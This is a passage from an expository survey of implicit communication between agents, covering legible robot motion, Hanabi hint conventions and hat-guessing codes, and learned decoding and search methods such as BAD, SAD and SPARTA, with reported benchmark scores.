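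*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several observers who each see a different part of the scene. For each observer, the planner counts only the part of the path that observer can see. It can also treat some observers as hostile and hide the goal from them by avoiding their view or heading for a decoy first. The planner's formula assumes that an observer who sees nothing gives the true goal a probability of zero. With two equally likely goals, that observer would still give it a probability of one half, so the formula overstates how much the robot gains by staying hidden.

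These methods take the observer's field of view as known. The robot in Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *In View or Out of View?*, infers it from what the person does. It starts with several possible viewing angles and uses Bayes' rule to favour those that best explain her actions. This inference depends on what she is trying to do, since a cook who walks past an onion may not have seen it or may not need it. The robot then adjusts its usual choice of action:

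choose the action a that minimises −log π(a) + λ × (expected share of the next few steps in view)

Here π(a) is the probability of that action under the robot's original policy. A negative λ steers the robot into view and a positive one steers it out. In a study with 12 participants, people completed more than three times as many cooking subtasks when the robot helped in view. In a driving task, however, they had fewer collisions when other cars stayed out of view. Those cars did not share the driver's goal, and seeing them gave the driver more to think about. The study is small, but it suggests that a planner should first determine whether the person needs to know the robot's goal.

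### Learned legible policies

Researchers have also trained policies to be legible, which avoids solving a new optimisation problem for every movement. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes the Policy Legible Markov Decision Process, which rewards each action according to how clearly it points to the agent's objective rather than to the alternatives. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) adds a penalty for actions that are likely under other policies, much as the human model discards hand positions typical of a competing reach. It needs no goal location, so it also applies to an agent that collects rewards in a region indefinitely. Both methods are closely related to the mutual-information rewards used to train teams of agents.

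Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, try to avoid exaggerating a robot's motion when its goal is already clear. They start with a diffusion model, which generates a path by gradually removing noise from a random one, and train it on 200 demonstrations per task. They then freeze it and train two small add-on networks, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. The robot uses the legible style if the wrong goal lies inside an ellipse around the route to the right one, and the efficient style otherwise.

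The researchers compared the new method with Legibility Diffuser, an earlier method that always pushes the path away from the wrong goal. On a combined score for a robot arm reaching for blocks, the new method scored 0.58 in ambiguous scenes, against 0.61 for Legibility Diffuser, and 0.74 in clear scenes, against 0.43. The score gives more weight to efficiency when the goals are far apart, so it favours a method that switches styles. The researchers also had to rebuild Legibility Diffuser because its code was not available.

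More importantly, Jacquet Crétides and colleagues measure legibility as distance from the wrong goal, with extra weight on early steps. This measure has no model of an observer, so an absurd detour would score highly, the failure that led Dragan and Srinivasa to limit trajectory cost. The new method is partly protected because it imitates demonstrations and is unlikely to exaggerate more than they do. But the team has not yet tested it with human observers, and every scene had only two goals.

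*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies legible motion to a robot that has no goal of its own but assists a person who is steering an arm. The person needs to know which object the robot has inferred she wants, so the robot moves legibly towards its best guess and takes more or less control to show how confident it is. She can then correct a wrong guess early, while the arm still has room to turn.

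## Hint conventions in the card game Hanabi

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players can see every hand except their own, and they use a small supply of hints to tell each other about their cards. Experienced players learn much more from a hint than its literal content because they also consider why a teammate chose to give it.

### The rules

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card in the stacks, so the top score is 25. Players hold five cards each, or four if there are four or five players, and turn them to face their teammates.

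On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in one teammate's hand. At least one card must match, and each hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens. The team gets a token back, up to the limit of eight, when someone discards a card or completes a stack. If a player plays a card that does not come next in its stack, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Losing the third life ends the game with a score of zero. Otherwise, the game ends when the team completes all five stacks, or when everyone has had one last turn after the deck runs out.

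*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the starting tokens, four from completed stacks and 17 from discards. With five players the maximum is only 22, because more unwanted cards are still in their hands when the deck runs out. It usually takes two hints to establish both the colour and the rank of a card, so the literal content of hints alone cannot identify all 25 cards the team needs.

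A hint is partly like an explicit message, since it helps the team only by informing someone. But players have no separate channel for hints, so giving one uses up a token and a turn that could have gone to playing a card. The implicit communication in Hanabi comes from which action a player chooses.

### Reading a hint as "play this"

In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019) distinguish the grounded information in a hint's literal content from the conventional information added by the player's choice to give that hint.

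Bard and colleagues describe a four-player position in which both levels matter. Three of the players are called Alice, Bob and Cathy here. Bob holds a red 1, which he could play now, and a yellow 1, which is useless because the yellow stack already has one. Cathy holds a blue 1 that she could play. Alice uses her turn to point out Bob's only red card.

Taken literally, her hint leaves only a 30% chance that the card is playable, because three of the ten red cards are 1s (ignoring the red cards Bob can see elsewhere). But Alice could have told Cathy about the blue 1 instead, and she would have had little reason to mention a red card that Bob could not use. If Bob thinks she is 20 times as likely to give this hint when the card is playable as when it is not, the odds rise from 3:7 to 60:7, or about 90%, and he should play it.

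A hint about Bob's 1s would have covered both the red 1 and the yellow 1 without showing which to play. Since Alice named the colour instead, Bob can also suspect that he has another 1, which she did not point out and which is not playable.

Bard and colleagues report, from observation rather than experiment, that even beginners play partly identified cards this way in their first game, without having agreed to. They also cite 2015 simulations by Osawa in which two-player strategies designed to recognise the partner's intention did better than fixed ones.

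### Save hints

Players also give hints to stop a teammate from discarding an important card. A teammate who mistakes such a hint for an instruction to play the card will lose both the card and a life, so experienced players agree on how to tell the two kinds of hint apart. One well-documented system comes from the H-Group, an online community. According to H-Group's *About*, the group began in February 2016 and agrees on its conventions at the start of each game.

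The system starts with the rule that players normally discard the oldest card they have received no hint about, called the *chop*. Alice can therefore see which card Bob is about to discard. If it is a 5, she tells him so. There is only one 5 of each colour, so Bob understands that he must keep the card, even without knowing its colour.

H-Group's *Save Clues* limits save hints to cards on the chop. Players may save 5s, 2s with no other copy in view, and any card whose other copies have all been discarded. A hint focused on a card in any other position means "play this".

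A hint about the chop can still be ambiguous. In one H-Group example, the next blue card the team needs is the 2. Bob already knows that his fifth and oldest card is a 5, so his chop is the fourth. Alice tells him that this fourth card is blue. Bob first thinks it could be the blue 2, which he could play immediately. He then sees a blue 4 in the discard pile, so Alice may instead be saving the only other blue 4. He writes down both possibilities, keeps the card and discards another.

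To give this hint, Alice has to predict Bob's next discard and trust him to check the discard pile. Bob has to consider both possible reasons for the hint. If the card is the blue 2, waiting only delays playing it, but if it is a blue 4, playing it now would make a perfect score impossible.

### The finesse

A finesse gets two cards played with one hint, including one that nobody has mentioned. In the example from H-Group's *The Finesse*, the red stack has reached 2. Bob holds the red 3, Cathy holds the red 4, and neither knows it. Bob plays next, then Cathy.

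| Event | What Bob infers | What Cathy infers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice points out Cathy's red card | "Alice wants Cathy to play this 4, but the 3 has to come first. I can't see a red 3 that anyone knows about, so Alice must mean that I have it." | "My card is red and Alice wants me to play it. It may be the 3." |
| Bob plays his newest unhinted card without knowing what it is, and it is the red 3 | | "Bob would only take that risk if he could see that my card needed a 3 before it. I have the 4." |
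| Cathy plays the red 4 | | |

Alice's hint works only if Bob reasons about what she can see in his hand and Cathy reasons about what Bob could see in hers. If Bob discards instead of playing, Cathy will keep thinking that she has the red 3 and may play the 4 too early. The H-Group therefore tells players to respond to a finesse immediately, even if they have another important card to play.

Bob can work out by logic alone that he has the red 3, but not where it is in his hand. Under the group's rule, he plays a card he already knows could be the red 3 if he has one, and otherwise plays his newest unhinted card. A player who didn't know this rule and had four unhinted cards might have to guess among them.

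### Signals without a hint

Plays and discards can also be signals. According to H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, if Alice discards when everyone knows that she has a card to play, she is warning of an emergency. When there are no clue tokens left, this can mean that Bob must not discard his chop. The warning delays Alice's play, although her discard also gives the team a clue token.

Other signals barely disrupt play. H-Group players agree on an order in which to play several 1s, and a player who skips one tells the next player to keep the card on the chop. The team still gets all its 1s, only in a different order.

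Chen (2023), an experienced player, reports in *the depth of hanabi* that even basic conventions produce a perfect score more often than not in the standard game, if players make few mistakes. In harder variants, Chen found that players had to apply the conventions flexibly. They then have to judge whether a teammate's odd hint is a mistake or a deliberate exception.

### Hat-guessing codes

In *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display*, the mathematicians Cox, De Silva and colleagues (2015) proposed a very different way to use hints, based on a hat puzzle. Five people each wear a red or blue hat and can see every hat but their own. They guess their own colours aloud, one after another. If they guess at random, they get 2.5 right on average. If the first person instead says "blue" when the other four wear an odd number of blue hats, and "red" otherwise, each of the others can work out their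 own colour from that answer and the hats they see. The average then rises to 4.5.

In Hanabi, a player's hand takes the place of the hat. In the simpler of two strategies, everyone uses the same rules to work out the best move for each hand they can see. Numbers 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and 4 to 7 mean "discard" for the same four positions. The hinter adds up the numbers of the four teammates and signals the remainder after division by 8:

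s = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) mod 8

Each teammate can see the other three hands, so each subtracts those hands' numbers from the signal, modulo 8, to find their own. Suppose the four numbers are 3, 6, 1 and 4. They add up to 14, so the signal is 14 modulo 8, which is 6.

| Recommended move | Number | Sum of the other three | Signal minus that sum, mod 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the fourth card | 3 | 6 + 1 + 4 = 11, or 3 mod 8 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
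| Discard the third card | 6 | 3 + 1 + 4 = 8, or 0 mod 8 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Play the second card | 1 | 3 + 6 + 4 = 13, or 5 mod 8 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Discard the first card | 4 | 3 + 6 + 1 = 10, or 2 mod 8 | 6 − 2 = 4 |

The hinter still has to signal the 6 with a legal hint. A rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player on the left means 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a colour hint to the same players means 4, 5, 6 or 7. The hinter therefore names a colour in the third player's hand. Any colour in that hand will do, because the code depends only on who receives the hint and whether it names a rank or a colour.

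A hint chosen from eight possibilities carries at most 3 bits. Yet each of the four teammates can gain up to 3 bits about their own best move, because each combines the hint with a different set of visible hands.

The recommendations can become out of date before everyone has acted. If two players have a red 2, the hinter may recommend that both play it, and the second to do so will lose a life. Cox and colleagues therefore have players follow a recommendation to play only if nobody has played a card since the hint, or if one person has and the team has made fewer than two errors. In simulations, teams often made two errors but never a third.

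Their second strategy uses the eight numbers to identify cards. Each hint targets the card in each hand that seems most likely to be playable based only on what everyone knows. The players divide the possible identities of that card into eight groups, and its owner learns from the number which group is correct. All cards that the team no longer needs go into one group, since nobody has to distinguish between them. As many of the other groups as possible contain only one identity, so one hint often identifies a card completely, and two hints always identify a card that the team still needs.

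Cox and colleagues simulated a million five-player games with each strategy. The recommendation strategy averaged 23.00 points and got a perfect score in 16% of games. The second strategy averaged 24.68 points and got a perfect score in 76%. Simulated players who cheated by looking at their own cards averaged 24.87, but they followed simple rules, so this is not the highest score possible.

### Scores with two to five players

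Programmers have written bots for both kinds of convention. SmartBot keeps track of what everyone knows about each card and uses this to predict what its partners will do. FireFlower follows human-style conventions and considers how its partner is likely to respond to each possible action. HatBot uses the recommendation strategy, and WTFWThat a version of the second hat strategy that works with two to five players. Bard and colleagues report these average scores, with the share of perfect games in brackets:

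| Bot | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 23.12 (13.8%) | 22.19 (2.1%) | 20.25 (under 0.01%) |
| FireFlower | 22.56 (52.6%) | 21.05 (40.2%) | 21.78 (26.5%) | not reported |
| HatBot | not reported | not reported | not reported | 22.56 (14.7%) |
| WTFWThat | 19.45 (0.28%) | 24.20 (49.1%) | 24.83 (87.2%) | 24.89 (91.5%) |

WTFWThat has the lowest score with two players and the highest with three or more. This is mostly because a hint in the original code can convey more information when there are more players. With five players, the hinter chooses among four recipients and two kinds of hint, which makes eight signals, so a hint can give each of the four teammates 3 bits, or 12 bits in total. With two players, there is only one recipient and therefore two signals, so a hint can give 1 bit in total. These figures apply only roughly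 to WTFWThat, which is a variant of the original strategy.

SmartBot does much worse with five players than with two. This is probably because an ordinary hint mainly helps the player who receives it, while a larger team has more hands to cover and fewer hints.

FireFlower's programmer designed it to maximise the chance of a perfect score, so it achieves more perfect games than SmartBot with two, three and four players, even though its average scores are lower. There are no comparable figures for people. Bard and colleagues say that experienced human teams are generally considered stronger than bots with human-style conventions, but online players often abandon a game once they can no longer get a perfect score, which biases the data. People can also learn from a teammate's eye movements or hesitation, which the bots cannot.

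### What a stranger could work out

*Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (quuxplusone, 2018), by the programmer who wrote SmartBot, compares human conventions to finding a friend after agreeing to meet at City Hall but not exactly where. The obvious place to wait is the main entrance. A thoughtful stranger could understand many Hanabi hints in the same way. Alice's hint about the red 1 makes sense to anyone who assumes she wants to help, and a hint about a 5 that Bob is about to discard makes sense to anyone who knows there is only one copy of that card.

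The team has to agree on a hat code like this beforehand, because nobody could work it out. The eight numbers could correspond to the eight kinds of hint in 40,320 ways, and nothing in the game favours one over another. Will, another experienced player, says that even people who use conventions tend to frown on hat-guessing because it is too strong and reduces the game to mathematics.

Human systems also contain arbitrary rules. Under one advanced H-Group rule, if Alice names the colour of a 5 and Bob would have to play two or more unknown cards before it, he should instead play his second-newest unhinted card at once. A stranger would be no more likely to guess this rule than a hat code. Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi* warns that a game is doomed if players follow different conventions, and advises discussing them before starting.

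The two kinds of convention can give the same hint conflicting meanings. In the worked example, the hinter names a colour in the third player's hand, perhaps by pointing out that the first card is blue. Under the hat code, this means the third player should play the second card. A player who didn't know the code would reasonably play the blue one.

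## Bayesian decoding of a partner's actions

People designed all the Hanabi conventions described above. Foerster and colleagues wanted agents to develop their own conventions through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries different actions and adjusts its policy to earn more reward. Their method, the *Bayesian action decoder* (BAD), gives both players the same procedure for working out what an action reveals.

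### The public belief

To decode Alice's action, Bob has to know how she chose it. But her choice depends on what she believes about her own cards, which depends on how she read Bob's earlier actions, and so on. If each player had to model the other's beliefs about beliefs, the calculation would never end.

BAD avoids this by using a *public belief*, which is the belief about private information that anyone could compute from public events alone. A spectator who couldn't see any of the hands would still know every hint, play and discard, and could use them to estimate what each player holds:

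B = P(cards in the players' hands | all public events so far)

Alice and Bob can both compute B and will get the same answer, so neither has to guess at the other's version.

Players who acted on the public belief alone would ignore the cards they can see. Foerster and colleagues took their solution from control theory. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) imagined a coordinator who knows only the information that all the agents share. The coordinator can't tell Alice which action to take, because the right action depends on what she sees, so it gives her a *prescription* that maps everything she might see to an action. Alice then takes the action assigned to what she actually sees.

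The coordinator's choice depends only on common information, so each agent can work it out alone and no agent has to act as the coordinator. Nayyar and colleagues proved that every strategy available to the original team has an equivalent coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa, so the team can plan this way without doing worse.

It also makes the search for a good strategy easier. In their small example, two agents each see a common bit and a private bit, and each chooses between two actions. Each agent has 16 possible policies, so a brute-force search compares 256 pairs. The coordinator can handle each value of the common bit separately, comparing 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, or 32 in total.

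Foerster and colleagues call the coordinator the *public agent*. When it is Alice's turn in Hanabi, BAD works as follows:

1. The public agent uses the public belief to pick a mapping from every hand Alice might see to an action.
2. Alice applies the mapping to the hand she does see and takes that action.
3. Both players rule out every hand for which the mapping would have given a different action, and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

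The third step is Bayes' rule with a policy that involves no chance. If h is a hand Alice might see, m is the mapping and u is her action, the new belief is

P(h | u) = 1[m(h) = u] × B(h) / Σ_h′ 1[m(h′) = u] × B(h′)

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

### Why the untaken actions matter

Suppose Bob's newest card is one of four types, none of them red, with public probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Alice can see which it is. Bob also has an older red card, so she can legally hint red, but the hint's literal content does not help him distinguish the four types. The table shows what he learns from the hint under two different mappings.

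| Newest card | Prior | First mapping | After "hint red" | Second mapping | After "hint red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.4 | play | 0 | play | 0 |
| Type 2 | 0.3 | hint red | 0.6 | discard | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0.2 | hint red | 0.4 | hint red | 1 |
| Type 4 | 0.1 | discard | 0 | discard | 0 |

If the card is type 3, Alice hints red under both mappings. Under the first mapping, Bob is still unsure, because she would also have hinted red for type 2. Under the second, she would have discarded for type 2, so Bob can infer from the hint that the card is type 3. The meaning of her action depends on what she would have done for a different card.

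This extra clarity makes a discard more ambiguous. Under the first mapping, a discard proves that the card is type 4, but under the second, it leaves a 75% chance that the card is type 2. Bob needs 1.85 bits to identify the type, and on average Alice's action gives him about 1.36 bits under the first mapping and 1.52 under the second.

The public agent therefore faces a decision problem of its own, which Foerster and colleagues call the *public belief Markov decision process*. Its state consists of the public belief and the visible state of the game, and each of its "actions" is a whole mapping. Leaving out the visible state and discounting, the value of a belief is

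V(B) = max over m of E[reward + V(B′)]

where B′ is the belief after everyone has seen the action. A mapping affects both terms. It determines what Alice does now, and it also determines what Bob will know next. The best mapping can therefore include a move with a poor immediate reward, if that move tells Bob enough to earn more later.

### Exploring without blurring the signal

A learning agent has to try unfamiliar actions, partly at random, to find out whether they are any good. But the more randomly Alice acts, the less her actions depend on what she sees, and the less Bob can infer from them.

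BAD resolves this conflict by choosing the mapping at random and then following it exactly. The players share a random seed before the game, so they both draw the same mapping. If they draw the second one in the table, Bob knows this, so a red hint proves type 3 even while the team is still testing whether the convention works.

Foerster and colleagues first tested the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) in a two-step game before turning to Hanabi, a harder test. In the two-step game, each player has one of two cards and chooses one of three actions, and the second player sees the first one's action. If both always choose the second action, they earn 8 points without communicating. They can earn 10 every time if the first player's action reveals her card. BAD clearly outscored a standard method that adjusts the probabilities of individual actions, though in a later test on this game, simple independent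 learners did about as well as BAD.

### What the approximations cost

A two-player game of Hanabi starts with about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands, too many to track. BAD therefore keeps a separate probability distribution for each card position. These *factorised* beliefs lose information about combinations of cards. If Bob learns from an action that exactly one of two cards is playable, he can record only that each has a 50% chance of being playable, which wrongly allows for both or neither being playable.

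Separate distributions can also contradict the card counts. For example, two positions could each have a 90% chance of being the only red 5. BAD corrects this by repeatedly adjusting each position for what the others probably hold:

new belief for a card ∝ (copies unseen − copies expected in other positions) × fit with hints × fit with past actions

If one position has a 90% chance of being the red 5, the other positions share the remaining 10%. This makes the beliefs more consistent but does not recover the lost combinations.

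The last factor in that formula also takes too much computation to calculate exactly. BAD estimates it by sampling hands and checking how often the mapping would produce the action Alice took. It used 3,000 legal hands during training and 20,000 in the final test. Using fewer samples reduces computation but makes the belief noisier, and a rare card may hardly appear in the sample. For stability, the final belief gives 1% of its weight to a version that ignores what actions reveal, which also prevents a sampling error from ruling out the true card.

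The public agent can't compare every possible mapping from hands to actions, because the number of mappings grows exponentially with the number of hands Alice might see. Instead, a neural network gives the probability of each action for each hand, and BAD draws the action for each hand separately. BAD therefore can't deliberately assign different actions to two hands while exploring. If the network gives "hint red" and "hint yellow" equal chances for both hands, half of the mappings BAD draws will use the same hint for both.

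The shared seed adds no computation, but both players must have the same seed, network and public belief. A partner missing any of these can't reconstruct the mapping. BAD therefore works in *self-play*, where agents play with copies of themselves or with the partners they trained with.

### Two-player results

Foerster and colleagues compared BAD with two recurrent neural networks, whose memory of earlier events could let them learn to interpret actions without an explicit calculation. Both networks received beliefs based on hints and card counts, and the stronger one also received the correction for cards in other positions. Each learned agent played 100,000 test games.

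| Agent | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| BAD | 24.174 | 58.6% |
| Stronger recurrent baseline | 23.919 | 47.5% |
| Weaker recurrent baseline | 23.622 | 36.5% |
| FireFlower | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| SmartBot | 23.09 | 29.5% |

These scores were calculated under a lenient rule that lets a team keep its points after losing its third life, so they are higher than the scores given earlier for FireFlower and SmartBot. Under the strict rule, the same BAD agent averaged 23.917. It had trained under the lenient rule, which gave it less reason to avoid risky plays.

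The comparison with the recurrent baselines does not isolate the effect of decoding, because BAD also used a different network and exploration method. More direct evidence comes from BAD's own games, where Foerster and colleagues compared how much probability each belief gave to the cards players held. Correcting for other positions helped a little, and accounting for teammates' choices helped much more.

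They summarise the result by saying that about 40% of the information came from conventions, but elsewhere they say that decoding reduced uncertainty about the hands by about 40%. These claims are slightly different. Suppose a card starts with 4 bits of uncertainty, hints and card counts reduce this to 2, and conventions reduce it to 1.2. Conventions have then removed 40% of the remaining uncertainty but supplied only 29% of all the information. The claim about uncertainty seems safer because the measurement compares beliefs with and without decoding, though conventions contributed a great deal in either case.

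### The conventions it learned

In one easily spotted convention, when an agent hinted red or yellow, its partner played its newest card on the next turn in over 80% of cases. Players usually know least about their newest card, so a single hint that calls for it is useful. All the best agents that Foerster and colleagues studied used two colours in this way. After a hint of white or blue, the partner discarded its newest card in over 25% of cases. The agent also sometimes tried to play an unplayable card to tell its partner something.

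David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, looked at a small number of the games and described his findings in an email. The agent discarded its newest card by default, unlike H-Group players, who discard their oldest unhinted one. A green hint that did not touch the newest card seemed to mean that card was dangerous to discard, and in the cases he remembered, that card was always a 5.

The agent reliably protected the partner's newest card if it was a 5 or the last copy of a card. The partner could therefore infer from almost any other action, even one unrelated to the newest card, that this card was neither. The inference no longer held if the partner had an obviously safe card to discard, because protecting the newest card was then less urgent.

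Wu found most of the conventions understandable and the early play far more efficient than natural human conventions. The agent was weaker near the end of games. In one game that the team had nearly won, it gave a hint that mainly made its partner less likely to believe the truth about a card, and the partner then discarded a useful 4. Wu suggested that late mistakes lost so few points on average that training hardly corrected them. His comments cover only a few games, but they show that an efficient convention can still mislead a partner in situations where training did little to refine it.

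### The simplified action decoder

BAD needs a hand-built calculation of beliefs, many samples and knowledge of the game's rules. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to handle the conflict between exploration and signalling without any of these. Their method, SAD, uses ordinary *ε-greedy* exploration. With probability ε, the agent takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the *greedy* action, the one it currently estimates to be best. From a teammate's point of view, the probability of action u when Alice sees hand h is

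π(u | h) = (1 − ε) × 1[u is the greedy action for h] + ε / |U|

where |U| is the number of actions. The last term is the same for every hand, so no action ever rules out a hand completely.

Exploration most weakens signals about rare situations, such as a warning not to discard an important card. Two-player Hanabi has 20 actions. Suppose Alice acts at random with probability ε = 10%, the highest rate that Hu and Foerster used, and her greedy policy gives a certain hint for only one type of card. If Bob initially gives that type a 20% chance, the hint raises it to 98%, so exploration hardly matters. If he starts at 1%, the hint raises it only to 65%, because a random action is now a plausible explanation.

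Bard and colleagues had dealt with the problem by switching off exploration after a short initial phase. SAD keeps exploration on but, at each step of training, shows teammates both the action the agent takes, which may be random, and its greedy action, which affects the game only if the two are the same. If teammates interpret the greedy action, the ε terms disappear from Bayes' rule, and the update becomes the same filter that BAD uses.

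During training, the greedy action works much like an explicit message. The agents do not need this channel afterwards, because they stop exploring and always take the greedy action.

SAD uses a recurrent network that learns to use the history of actions, rather than calculating beliefs explicitly. An optional extra task also trains the network to predict hidden information. In the two-step game, SAD averaged 9.97 points out of 10, compared with about 9.5 for both BAD and independent learners. For Hanabi, Hu and Foerster trained each version 13 times. The table compares SAD without the extra task with an otherwise similar method that did not show teammates the greedy action.

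| Players | Average without greedy action | SAD average | Best SAD run | Perfect games in best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.83 | 23.87 | 24.01 | 52.4% |
| 3 | 23.71 | 23.69 | 23.93 | 48.1% |
| 4 | 23.03 | 23.27 | 23.81 | 41.5% |
| 5 | 21.18 | 22.06 | 23.01 | 13.9% |

With the extra task, the best two-player run reached 24.08, but it lowered average scores with three, four and five players. All these scores use the strict rule, under which BAD scored 23.917. BAD still played more perfect two-player games than SAD (58.6% against 56.1%), perhaps because of its riskier training.

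SAD's lead over BAD is weak evidence for the value of showing the greedy action. The best run of independent learners without it scored 23.97 with two players, so better training methods alone were enough to overtake BAD. Hu and Foerster call SAD's improvement over its baselines significant for two, four and five players, in average score, perfect games or both, but judging by the reported variation between runs, only the five-player gain is clear. SAD was also well behind the best hat-code bot with four and five players. Hu and Foerster suggest that this may be because SAD does not deliberately explore different conventions, whereas BAD does so by sampling whole mappings.

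### Adding search during play

BAD and SAD learn a policy in advance and follow it during the game. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) introduces SPARTA, which instead lets a player improve on an agreed policy, the *blueprint*, by simulating possible futures before each move.

In the simpler form of the method, only Bob searches. He keeps a list of possible hands and removes any hand for which Alice's blueprint would have given a different action. For each legal move, he samples hands from the list and simulates the rest of the game with both players following the blueprint. He departs from the blueprint only if another move looks better by more than 0.05 points. Lerer and colleagues proved that search cannot lower the expected score, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of simulations grows.

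Alice can't simply start searching too. If Bob has searched and she interprets his action using the blueprint, she will rule out the wrong hands. Lerer and colleagues found that several players performed poorly when they searched independently. To decode Bob's move correctly, Alice has to repeat his search for every hand he might have seen, and there could be nearly 10 million. SPARTA makes this feasible by waiting until later events have narrowed the possibilities. Even so, with SmartBot as the blueprint, a two-player game took about 90 processor core-hours when both players searched, compared with 2 when only one did.

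With a SAD blueprint, search by one player raised the two-player score from 24.08 to 24.53, and search by both raised it to 24.61, with 75.5% of games perfect. Search also raised SmartBot's score from 22.99 to 24.46, so the improvement does not depend on a learned convention.

SPARTA searches over only one move at a time and assumes that everyone will follow the blueprint afterwards, so it can't find a new signal that works only if the partner also responds in a new way. In *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021) allowed for such joint changes by briefly retraining the players' policy during the game. The retraining used the public belief, so each player could in principle repeat the calculation alone, but in practice the researchers ran it once and shared the result.

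In standard two-player Hanabi, joint search scored 24.62 and SPARTA scored 24.61 from the same blueprint, too small a difference to separate them. When Fickinger and colleagues limited the game to at most two hint tokens, joint search produced perfect games 31.0% of the time, against 26.9% for SPARTA with both players searching. Changing a convention during play seems to help more when hints are scarce, though standard Hanabi may leave too little room for improvement. Learned policies were already very strong without search, and Fickinger and colleagues cite a blueprint from *Learned Belief Search* (2021) that averaged 24.29.

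A newer program, Ataraxos, has improved on these results with every number of players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports its scores when all players search:

| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, best run | 24.01 | 23.93 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| SPARTA, one player searching | 24.53 | 24.61 | 24.49 | 23.91 |
| SPARTA, both searching | 24.61 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
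| Joint search by retraining | 24.62 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Ataraxos, all searching | 24.65 | 24.86 | 24.85 | 24.41 |

Ataraxos played perfect games 77.5% of the time with two players, 89.9% with three, 88.4% with four and 58.1% with five. It beats the hat-code bot WTFWThat easily with three players and very narrowly with four, but WTFWThat is still clearly better with five, scoring 24.89. A convention that people worked out mathematically therefore still beats the learned ones in the largest teams.

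Comparing these agents with people is harder. Experienced players told Lerer and colleagues that top two-player teams might achieve perfect games 60% to 70% of the time when they aim for them, but this is an informal estimate. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) compared language models in self-play with records of 80,699 human games from the website BoardGameGeek. The best models, o3 and Grok-3-mini, reached only about the lower quartile of human scores. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

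## Signals that emerge from shared reward alone

BAD and SAD both help agents decode each other's actions. Other researchers give their agents no such help, no message channel and no bonus for informing, and reward them only for the task. These agents can still learn to use each other's behaviour as information, but this learning is hard to start.

Suppose Alice knows which of two doors hides a prize, and Bob has to open one. She stands by the prize door with probability ½ + s, and he opens whichever door she is standing by with probability ½ + r. They win with probability

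(½ + s)(½ + r) + (½ − s)(½ − r) = ½ + 2sr

Bob gains nothing by following Alice if she stands at random (s = 0), and she gains nothing by standing in the right place if he ignores her (r = 0). Two beginners with s = r = 0.05 win 50.5% of the time, and a learning algorithm can easily miss an improvement of half a percentage point.

The problem goes away if Alice has her own reason to stand by the prize door. If she is there 90% of the time (s = 0.4), Bob's win rate rises by 8 percentage points when he raises r from 0 to 0.1. He can learn to read her position as a cue, and she then gains by making it clearer.

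### Three slow pursuers and a fast evader

For their experiments with the pursuit game described earlier, Grupen and colleagues used three pursuers, which could see only everyone's position and heading. The evader is usually faster and does not learn. It always takes the heading θ that minimises

Σ (1/rᵢ) cos(θ − θᵢ)

where rᵢ is the distance to pursuer i and θᵢ is its direction. This sends the evader towards the widest gap and away from the nearest pursuers. The arena wraps around at the edges, so the evader can't simply run away for good. A capture earns 50 points, and every other time step costs 0.1.

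Slow pursuers that move at random almost never catch the evader, so they have no success to learn from. Grupen and colleagues used two curricula to address this. One started the pursuers at 1.2 times the evader's speed and gradually slowed them to 0.4 times. The other made each pursuer run straight at the evader early in training, so that it learned to chase before it had to coordinate. The pursuers needed both curricula. With neither, they never received a positive reward, and with only the speed curriculum, they succeeded briefly but made no lasting progress.

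The researchers then compared the trained team with three others:

| Team | Can pursuers respond to teammates' positions? | Result as pursuers get slower |
|---|---|---|
| Each runs straight at the evader | No | Fails once the evader is as fast |
| Same training, but teammates hidden | No | Fails at 0.8 of the evader's speed |
| Hand-written encircling strategy | Yes | Fails at 0.8 |
| Full training, teammates visible | Yes | Still succeeds at 0.5 |

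The pursuers that could not see their teammates learned fixed roles, each always closing in from the same side. With full training, pursuers that could see their teammates each had a preferred side but adjusted their approach during the chase. This difference is good evidence that the successful pursuers used their teammates' positions.

### What the influence score adds

Grupen and colleagues also measured the mutual information between one pursuer's action and a teammate's action at the next step. The fully trained team reached 0.375 bits per step, and no other team exceeded 0.15. The fully trained team's score rose as the pursuers became slower and coordination became more important.

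This score measures whether two agents' actions are correlated, which can happen without either agent influencing the other. Suppose the evader keeps running left or keeps running right, with equal probability, and two pursuers each step the same way as the evader 90% of the time. The pursuers ignore each other, but their steps match 82% of the time. The score is 1 − H(0.82) ≈ 0.32 bits, all of it due to the evader's movement.

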